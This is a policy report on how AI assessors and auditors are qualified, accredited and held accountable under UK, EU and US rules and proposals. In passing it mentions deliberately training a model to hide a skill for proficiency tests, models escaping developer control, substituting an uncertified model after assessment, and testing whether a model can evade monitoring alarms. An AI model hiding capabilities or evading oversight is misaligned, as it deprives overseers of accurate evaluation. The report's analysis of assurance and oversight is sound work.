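The file of job applicants would cost little and be useful immediately. In New York, more than half of the published bias audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the ratio's definition. If every auditor had first analysed the same file, the organiser could have spotted the disagreement over comparison groups before employers relied on the results.

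Z-scores are less suitable for tests of what a model can do at its best. The American team scored highest in the 2024 pilot because it had put more work into its instructions. Under z-scoring, it would have received a warning for being more thorough. An organiser could avoid this by training a model to hide a particular skill and scoring assessors on whether they find it, with no penalty for finding more.

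Assessors who know they are taking part in an exercise will probably try harder than usual. The back-checks in Gujarat avoided this problem because auditors could not save their best work for a known test. A proficiency exercise shows what an assessor can do, but finding out how it normally performs requires unexpected checks on its ordinary work. Organisers would also need new items regularly, because participants may share the answers.

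### The UK's choice

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government weighed three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

| Option | Who or what receives approval | Expected benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person | Firms can show that their staff have the right skills | The necessary skills and training are still unclear |
| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | More consistent services | Slow, costly and hard to apply to bespoke work |
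| Accreditation | A firm | Credibility at home and abroad | Few standards to accredit against |

It chose to start with people because methods were changing too fast for process certification, which "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Approval can also be slow. Under an established scheme for security products, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accreditation would be hard to apply across the market because assurance firms offer such different services.

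The government did not want to set up a professional register immediately either. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would also help develop a skills framework and map the information assessors need from clients. The government suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

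Certifying people is cheaper than accrediting firms, and an exam syllabus is easier to revise than an international standard. But examiners also need some agreement on what good work looks like. Chowdhury told Fathom that to have recognised experts, "we do have to have something to assess them against". A qualified auditor may still work for a firm that rewards auditors for passing clients quickly. Some of Gujarat's auditors did good work under the old arrangement, so lack of skill was probably not the main problem. Accreditation at least examines the firm's finances and who makes its decisions.

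Accreditation has since advanced faster than the cautious roadmap implied, but only for bodies that certify AI management systems or the people who implement or audit them. BSI announced its UKAS accreditation for certifying these systems 11 weeks after the roadmap appeared. On 18 August 2026, PECB (2026) became the first organisation to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying the people. Both accreditations rest on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that was already finished, and neither covers the people who test models.

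The certifiers' standard, ISO/IEC 42006, may become a European standard. According to the German standards body DIN, a project to adopt it began in May 2026.

### What practitioners think

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and CDT studied whether AI assurance should become a profession. For that study, *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assessors, standards specialists and trainers. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed on how much of each they need and on who should accredit or certify them. Several supported technical standards as a source of consistency, while others had found that standards narrow what an assessor looks at.

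Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is not a "silver bullet". They recommend modular tracks, so that someone who assesses credit models can qualify in finance without studying social media. This would suit a varied field better than one general exam. It would also make a certificate more informative, because a hospital could look for an assessor who had qualified in the medical track.

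They also recommend that, where regulators exert no pressure, standards, certification and training should show how assurance supports clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This is harder to reconcile with independence. It may persuade more companies to hire assessors, but assessors who promote their work as good for business may find it awkward to report findings that stop a sale.

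### Is it too early?

Critics can reasonably ask what an accreditation body would check when nobody agrees on the right tests. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that "it's still the Wild West", with no hard standards for "what sufficient testing looks like". The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If an accreditation body endorsed a bad metric, it would encourage every assessor to adopt it.

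Yet Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system, because clients cannot tell which assessors have done this work before. An accreditation body can check an assessor's experience without deciding which test is best. It can also check whether the assessor discloses its methods, keeps usable records and has staff who understand the type of system they examine. For a narrow measurement with an agreed procedure, such as an impact ratio, it could check the results too. Buyers may read a general accreditation as approval of every test the assessor offers, so the certificate would have to name the tests it covers.

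Another objection is the cost to small firms. A large certifier can buy insurance, work without outsourcing and employ people with the required audit experience more easily than a five-person specialist firm can, and the firms accredited so far fit that pattern. Some of that cost buys protection, because an uninsured assessor may be unable to compensate anyone for a careless certificate. But the experience rules may exclude a specialist in how models fail who lacks ten days of management-system auditing, while admitting an experienced security auditor who has spent only a year on AI. Certifying individuals by specialism, or accrediting small firms for single tests, would let in more of these specialists.

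Accreditation could also sideline assessors who work without the company's consent. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to have a contract with every client and to keep most of what they learn confidential. ProPublica could not have investigated the scores used in American courts on those terms. If regulators and buyers accepted findings only from accredited assessors, companies could dismiss work like ProPublica's as unaccredited. This may be one reason accreditation was so unpopular in the 2022 survey of auditors.

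Regulators can avoid this by requiring accreditation only for issuing certificates, and leaving anyone free to examine a system and publish the results. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires a certifier to investigate outsiders' complaints about the companies it has certified, and the certifier may respond with a visit at short notice. A journalist who found that a certified vendor's chatbot was missing emergencies could therefore file a complaint that the certifier would have to investigate. The certifier would decide with the vendor and the journalist whether to make the outcome public.

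## How does European Union law govern assessors?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives some private assessors the power to keep a product off the market. The Act calls them notified bodies, because a member state checks each one and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states that it may carry out assessments. Most AI systems don't need to be assessed by a notified body. The Act has looser rules for those who evaluate general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

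### When a provider may assess itself

Every AI system that the Act classes as high-risk needs a conformity assessment. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| Type of system | Example | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Software that recognises faces in a crowd | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
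| Other sensitive uses, such as employment, education and credit | Hiring software | The provider |
| AI in a product that EU safety law already covers | A medical device or a lift | Whoever that product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The AI Act does not require an outside assessor for hiring software, although New York requires employers to have it independently audited. Under the Act, the vendor must meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, but assesses its own compliance.

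A triage chatbot could fall into two categories. The Act lists emergency triage among the sensitive uses, which would let the vendor assess its own product. But software that guides diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device of a class that a notified body must assess. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, resolves this overlap by giving the product law priority.

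For products, the AI Act's high-risk label depends on whether existing law requires outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this leaves a gap for custom-made medical devices. Medical-device law exempts most of these from outside assessment, even when it classifies them as dangerous. AI that serves as a safety component in an exempt device is therefore not subject to notified-body assessment or to any of the Act's high-risk requirements.

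The Act's own procedure goes considerably deeper than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its routines for designing, testing and monitoring the product. It then studies the technical documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It may also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, during which the body carries out periodic audits.

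### What a notified body must show

Article 31 sets the conditions for becoming a notified body:

- It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use the high-risk systems they assess, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
- It must always have enough staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. If it subcontracts work, it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the result.
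- It must carry liability insurance, unless its member state accepts the liability.
- It must keep what it learns confidential, except where the law requires disclosure, and protect its own computer systems.

A candidate applies to the notifying authority in its country, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body. Other member states and the Commission then have two weeks to object, or two months if the candidate relied on other evidence. In Germany, existing authorities will normally remain responsible for their sectors. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that the agency already approves assessors of radio equipment and will also approve assessors of AI in that equipment.

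The notifying authority also monitors the body after designating it, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The authority can make it cancel certificates that the body should not have issued. If the Commission doubts a body's competence and the member state does not act, the Commission can withdraw the designation itself. This power to override a lenient national authority matters because a certificate from any one country gives access to the whole EU market.

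The provider still pays, and under the Act's own procedure it may normally choose any notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority does the assessment instead. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting these assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

### How many bodies are ready?

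Few or no assessors had probably been designated under the AI Act by late 2026. The rules on designation had applied since August 2025, but many countries had no authority to apply them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, only nine of the 27 member states had named both their notifying and their market surveillance authorities by 17 June 2026, and six had named neither.

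Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that designation could start only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about 18 months to designate the bodies and have them assess every medical device that contains high-risk AI. The association had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). The shortage was clear by then, although the association's members would benefit from an easier route to designation.

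Some assessors have gained accreditation, the step before designation. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026) that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the Act. But only a member state can designate the company as a notified body.

Firms already accredited to certify companies' management systems to ISO/IEC 42001 need more than that accreditation to act as assessors under the Act's own procedure. For those assessors, European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products. Jacobs and colleagues agree, because an assessor accredited only for management systems has not shown that it can judge the technology.

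### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for sensitive uses, including biometrics and hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for the delays.

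Systems already on the market by those dates can stay there without an assessment unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid the assessment that a rival launching a month later would need. Software that changes every few weeks may soon lose the exemption.

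The Omnibus also makes it easier to become a notified body. An organisation that already assesses products under several EU laws has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act, and the same application can cover designation under a product law if that law allows it. Existing notified bodies may assess the AI in the products they cover before they are designated under the AI Act, if their earlier approval covered the Act's main tests of independence and competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028.

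The status of a body that is still waiting after that date is unclear. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but the preamble describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026. If the preamble is followed, the power would end six months before the start of the duties it was meant to help with.

Designations will state what each body may assess. A new annex lists codes for 11 groups of products, three kinds of biometric system and eight kinds of technology, including generative AI, agents and systems that process images. A body with only the code for image processing would need another code to assess a chatbot. These codes resemble the modular qualifications that Groves and colleagues recommended for individual assessors.

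The final text of Article 43 also corrects a flaw in the Commission's first proposal by requiring checks on both the AI system and the organisation behind it. Under the original Act, some product procedures required a check only on the system. The proposal would have added a check on the organisation but dropped the guaranteed check on the system, which Jacobs and colleagues described as inverting the weakness. They argue that both checks are necessary, partly because a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning.

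Other changes reduce the number of outside assessments. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Act's main procedure no longer covers machinery, whose own law is to include equivalent requirements by August 2028. Manufacturers whose product law lets them avoid a notified body by following standards may still do so if they also follow standards that cover the AI requirements.

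A small group of providers will no longer be able to choose their own assessor. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into very large platforms. The systems in this group that need an outside assessment will mostly be biometric. The Commission assigns each of these assessments to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment avoided.

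### Standards and the people who write them

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, then checks the result and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, though they can rebut the presumption with evidence that the system falls short. A provider may use another method but has to show that it is good enough.

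The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In July 2026 the European Union still cited their late arrival as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties.

Late standards send more work to notified bodies, because a provider of biometric software cannot assess itself without a standard to follow. They also leave those bodies without common criteria. One notified body might accept a triage chatbot that misses 18 of 200 emergencies and another might refuse it, and neither would clearly be wrong. Team-NB expects assessments to become more complex as a result, and practices to differ between countries.

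Finished standards may not remove all of that disagreement. In a standard that covers every kind of AI, it is easier to describe how to choose and test an error rate than to set one for triage. The Commission can write common specifications if the standards are missing or inadequate, but it would face the same problem.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes. In principle anyone with relevant expertise can join through a national body, but the work takes years and participants mostly cover their own costs, which favours large companies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in January 2025 that just over half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. European consumer groups and trade unions may attend and comment but have no vote.

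Companies know what is technically feasible, and a standard written without them might be unusable. But these standards also determine matters such as how much bias is acceptable, on which software engineers have no special authority. Assessors take part too, and under the Act, notified bodies are expected either to join the standards work or to keep up with it. They may therefore help write the criteria that create demand for their services.

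### Evaluators of general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

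Outside evaluation was among the most disputed points in the drafting. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (March 2025), Soder and Oueslati argued that if only developers tested their models, they would be setting and marking their own exams. They also thought that small European companies needed independent evidence about models whose makers offer them "take it or leave it" terms. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

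The final Code came close to this. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or unless they cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of such a search. A signatory that finds no qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

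To qualify, evaluators need substantial expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect trade secrets. They may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must reach their conclusions free of its control. Developers must give evaluators enough access, time and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

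Soder and Oueslati had also asked the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, but the Code does not include one. Developers of the most powerful models decide whether an evaluator is qualified, and whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to need no outside test. By contrast, a notified body must satisfy a public authority before it can assess face-recognition software.

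The Commission can check the results itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can examine only a few models closely each year, so it will depend on outside evaluators for much of its information.

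### Five years of lessons in one: the platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, such as assessing the platform's risks to users or keeping a public archive of advertisements. The auditor must not sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and can audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row.

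The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Meta and Google and KPMG auditing TikTok. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, which also sells bias audits in New York, audited Wikipedia. The independence rules allow EY's audits even though it already audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company.

The auditors found that platforms met most of their duties, but several reports contained negative verdicts. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least informative about the issues that most warranted public concern. The accountants among them followed their profession's assurance standards, which do not bind consultancies or AI specialists. When the law did not define a term, auditors often relied on the platform's own interpretation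 or benchmark.

The law standardised the verdicts but not the tests auditors use to reach them, and no two firms audited the same platform for the same period. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a platform with more negative verdicts behaved worse or had a stricter auditor.

Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) had expected some of these problems. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* cites the danger of "audit capture", in which a platform uses its market power to influence the auditors it hires. They argue that effective oversight also needs researchers, journalists and civil society groups who have no contract with the platform. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request platform data. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the AI Act for giving them no equivalent right, which makes it hard for outsiders to check a notified body's work.

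The Omnibus makes a very large platform's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but a weak platform audit could delay the discovery of a fault in the AI.

### The breast-implant case

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

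TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. The implants' design documents described the approved gel, and PIP hid the unapproved material before visits. But Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued for €40,000, argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. TÜV Rheinland had never inspected those records or tested a finished implant.

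In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent in assessing the same factory.

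The EU tightened the rules for notified bodies for medical devices in 2013 and replaced them in 2017. These bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples from production or the market. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other member states examine each body before it is designated. Many of the old bodies did not requalify quickly, and in 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because too few bodies were available. Team-NB doubts the timetable for AI because of that experience.

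PIP's kind of substitution is easier with AI, because a provider could submit one version of a model for assessment and sell another without needing a second supply of raw material. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a dishonest provider would not report one. An assessor could check for substitution by querying the product that customers use, without warning, and comparing its answers with those of the certified version, just as it could test an implant taken from a hospital shelf.

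Medical devices that contain AI are still subject to the stricter visits, because medical device law continues to apply to them. For biometric systems, the AI Act requires periodic audits and lets the notified body run extra tests during them, but it does not require unannounced visits or tests of products on sale. Public market surveillance authorities can inspect without notice if they have enough staff.

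The stricter rules for medical devices may change, because a reform is before the European Parliament. The TÜV-Verband, the trade association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns that the reform would create exemptions from the AI Act and reduce the number of independent assessments. The association's members, including TÜV Rheinland, would lose work under the reform.

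## What do American laws and proposals ask of assessors?

The United States has no equivalent of the European notified body. No federal law requires an AI developer to hire an outside assessor, and no federal agency decides who may act as one. New York City's bias-audit law covers only hiring software and the employers that use it. Illinois will require developers of frontier models to undergo outside audits from 2028, while California and New York require only disclosure. Members of Congress have drafted a federal system, and in September 2026 six companies made a voluntary commitment at the White House.

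Several proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses or recognises. The table compares the Illinois law and the White House commitment with the most detailed federal proposal, section 112 of a draft bill from June 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, section 112 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Discussion draft | Voluntary commitment |
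| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Does it follow the framework, and is the framework good enough? | Do the developer's controls work as intended? |
| Qualification | "Qualified" | A federal centre must approve the assessor's whole plan of work | None stated |
| Independence | No financial interest in the developer | Independence from the AI industry, with disclosure of funding | "Independent", with no definition |
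| Access | The Act sets access duties | Unredacted records, staff and systems on request | None stated |
| Reporting | Public summary and redacted report within 30 days | Confidential report to the federal centre | Report to a committee of the developer's board |
| Who licenses | No licence reported | The federal centre | Nobody |
| Who can revoke | No licence to revoke | The federal centre | Nobody |
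| Liability | No private lawsuits under the Act | Immunity from most claims after a catastrophe | None stated |

All three deal mainly with disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An assessor could satisfy any of them without examining whether a model treats people fairly or protects their personal data.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, its written plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Neither law requires the developer to hire an auditor. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that under such laws developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

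SB 53 requires the developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by reporting that. The amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

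Under these duties, the public learns whether an outsider took part but not whether the outsider was competent. One developer might give a specialist laboratory two months with a new model and another might pay a consultant for two days, and both could report a third-party evaluation.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first state law to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty starts a year later and applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

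The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology. The framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the developer decides what to promise on each topic.

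Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and developer B promises that a committee will discuss such a model before release. B's committee discusses a dangerous model and approves it. A holds back a similar model but forgets to file one of the test records its framework requires. An auditor could give B a clean report and find a fault at A. From these reports, readers could compare how well the two companies keep their promises, but not how safe their models are.

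Carahsoft's summary describes the auditor as "qualified" and free of any financial interest in the developer. That presumably excludes shareholders, but it cannot exclude everyone who receives an audit fee, or no commercial firm could do the work. The developer still chooses its auditor. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose theirs, and those auditors under-reported violations. None of the published legal summaries describes a licence or register for auditors, so the developer will probably decide first who is qualified, and the state attorney general may challenge that choice later.

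The law's main strength is that it requires publication. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send the results to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Few companies both train frontier models and earn more than $500 million, so a missing report should be much easier to notice than it is in New York City.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the fines are small for the developers that the audit duty covers. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of any such developer's yearly revenue. Later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

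### Registers and licences in the states

Under the IVO model, private organisations, rather than the government, examine developers. A state or federal agency licenses these organisations and takes away the licence of any that do the work badly. The developer hires one of the licensed organisations.

Two states took steps towards this model in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and presented evidence at the California hearings.

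California passed two measures. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration alone only identifies an auditor, and whether it also becomes evidence of competence will depend on the standards the working groups write.

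If California defines an audit broadly, its ban on unregistered audits might unintentionally apply to journalists and academics who test a product without the company's consent, as ProPublica did. Limiting the definition to audits that a law requires would avoid this.

Virginia has not yet decided what to require. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs, through an existing agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

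### How section 112 would license an assessor

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much broader federal law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would put CAISI, the federal centre that already tests models before release, in charge of IVOs. CAISI would have $100 million a year for this and its other work, and could charge fees to IVOs and large developers.

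An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan to CAISI. The plan must describe:

- how it will check that a developer obeys the law and its own framework
- how it will judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with new models.

CAISI could grant the licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate for every category of catastrophic risk. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. Few organisations are expert in all of them. Specialists such as SecureBio might have to combine to obtain a licence, unless CAISI accepted plans that relied on subcontractors.

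The federal independence test is also hard to apply. In Illinois the auditor must have no financial interest in the company it audits, but the federal applicant must be independent of the whole industry. An IVO's clients would be AI developers, and after a few years most of its income might come from them. CAISI would have to explain in its regulations how an organisation can earn most of its income from the industry and still be independent of it.

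The grounds for losing a licence are unusually broad. CAISI must revoke it if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously departs from the plan or loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. CAISI must also revoke the licence if models the IVO verified fail to reach "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, so an IVO could lose its licence over a model it had examined carefully. That would encourage strictness but might also discourage good organisations from applying.

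### A judgement about benefits and disasters

Every six months, a large frontier developer would need a licensed IVO to examine both its compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. This goes beyond the Illinois audit. In the example above, the IVO could object that developer B had promised too little, even if B had kept its promise.

Obernolte and Trahan define protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $30 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would calculate an expected cost of $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one that puts it at 5% would calculate $50 billion and reject them. No existing test can measure this probability accurately enough to decide between the two estimates.

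IVOs could also disagree about which benefits to count. One might count only the developer's revenue, and another might include diseases that the model could help to cure. Each applicant also proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could each follow an approved plan and still reach opposite findings. The minimum requirements that CAISI must set for audits could reduce these differences, but only if they specify how to estimate risks and benefits as well as which topics to cover.

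### Access and reports under the draft

A developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could impose only narrow security rules and confidentiality agreements, and the IVO would have to report any important limit on what it saw. No frontier developer now has such a legal duty in the United States, and evaluators have had to accept whatever access they could negotiate.

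The IVO would send CAISI a report on the scope, period, materials, methods, limitations and findings of its assessment. A senior partner would sign the report and certify that it omits nothing important and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The report would include much of what readers need to compare two assessments.

But few people would see the individual reports. They would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across the industry. State attorneys general could opt in to receive individual reports. A developer with a favourable report could presumably release it while its rivals kept theirs private, as some employers did in New York City. The Illinois audit would be less demanding but would give the public more to compare.

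Some duties have short deadlines because AI changes quickly. If an IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained a new ability, it must tell CAISI within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond. If a violation creates an imminent risk of catastrophe, the IVO must refer it to the attorney general within seven days.

CAISI could also order an extra audit to reproduce or validate an earlier one. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the developer would obtain the second audit and could hire the same IVO to do it.

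An IVO would sometimes have to judge its own advice, because it would recommend corrections to the developer's safeguards and then sign an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to do this. The federal approach would probably fix problems faster, but a second assessor would be better placed to judge the fixes.

### Immunity for the assessor

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused when a catastrophic risk of a model it audited becomes reality, except for deaths or serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and would lose if the IVO had followed the section and CAISI's rules and guidelines.

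The draft defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not recover anything from the IVO, even if it had knowingly approved worthless safeguards. The immunity might not cover a smaller accident, in which case the IVO would be better protected when the harm was greater.

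There is a case for some protection from liability. A frontier audit may cost $1 million or more, and an assessor earning that amount could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Insurers might refuse to cover such a loss, and careful organisations might stay out of the market. A cap on damages, or immunity that excluded gross negligence, would also have addressed that problem while leaving assessors with more to lose from careless work.

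The draft prohibits auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. The main penalty for a dishonest IVO would be the suspension or loss of its licence.

Obernolte and Trahan adapted the immunity clause from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs, and one passage still refers to a "covered countermeasure". Other parts of the draft are also unfinished. If a company gives CAISI information in the course of CAISI's duties, one clause prevents any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include reviewing audits and referring violations to the attorney general, so the clause could undermine the draft's other enforcement provisions.

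### Sunset, pre-emption and the new Congress

Section 112 would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have a year to obtain their first audit, which leaves time for four or five rounds of audits before the section expires. That may be enough to show whether a rule is badly written, but perhaps not which IVOs are reliable.

For the same three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how companies deploy and use those models. The Illinois audits cover some of both, so a court might have to decide how much of the audit duty Illinois could still enforce. Developers would probably prefer one national audit to several state ones, but if Congress enacted the pre-emption and removed section 112, they might have no audit duty.

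The FRONTIER Act is also before Congress. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records that a company makes at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year after a release can learn only how managers now explain it.

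Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it, and Obernolte and Trahan would have to bring their proposal to the new Congress. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

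### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls must also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
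2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company corrects the faults they find.

The third layer leaves the companies wide discretion. As with the Illinois audit, the assessor checks whether controls do what the company intended, not whether its aims were adequate. Either an "auditor" or an "evaluator" would seem to satisfy the accord, but their reports would be evidence of different things. An accounting firm might trace how staff handled 50 security alerts, while a technical laboratory might try to make the model evade the alarm.

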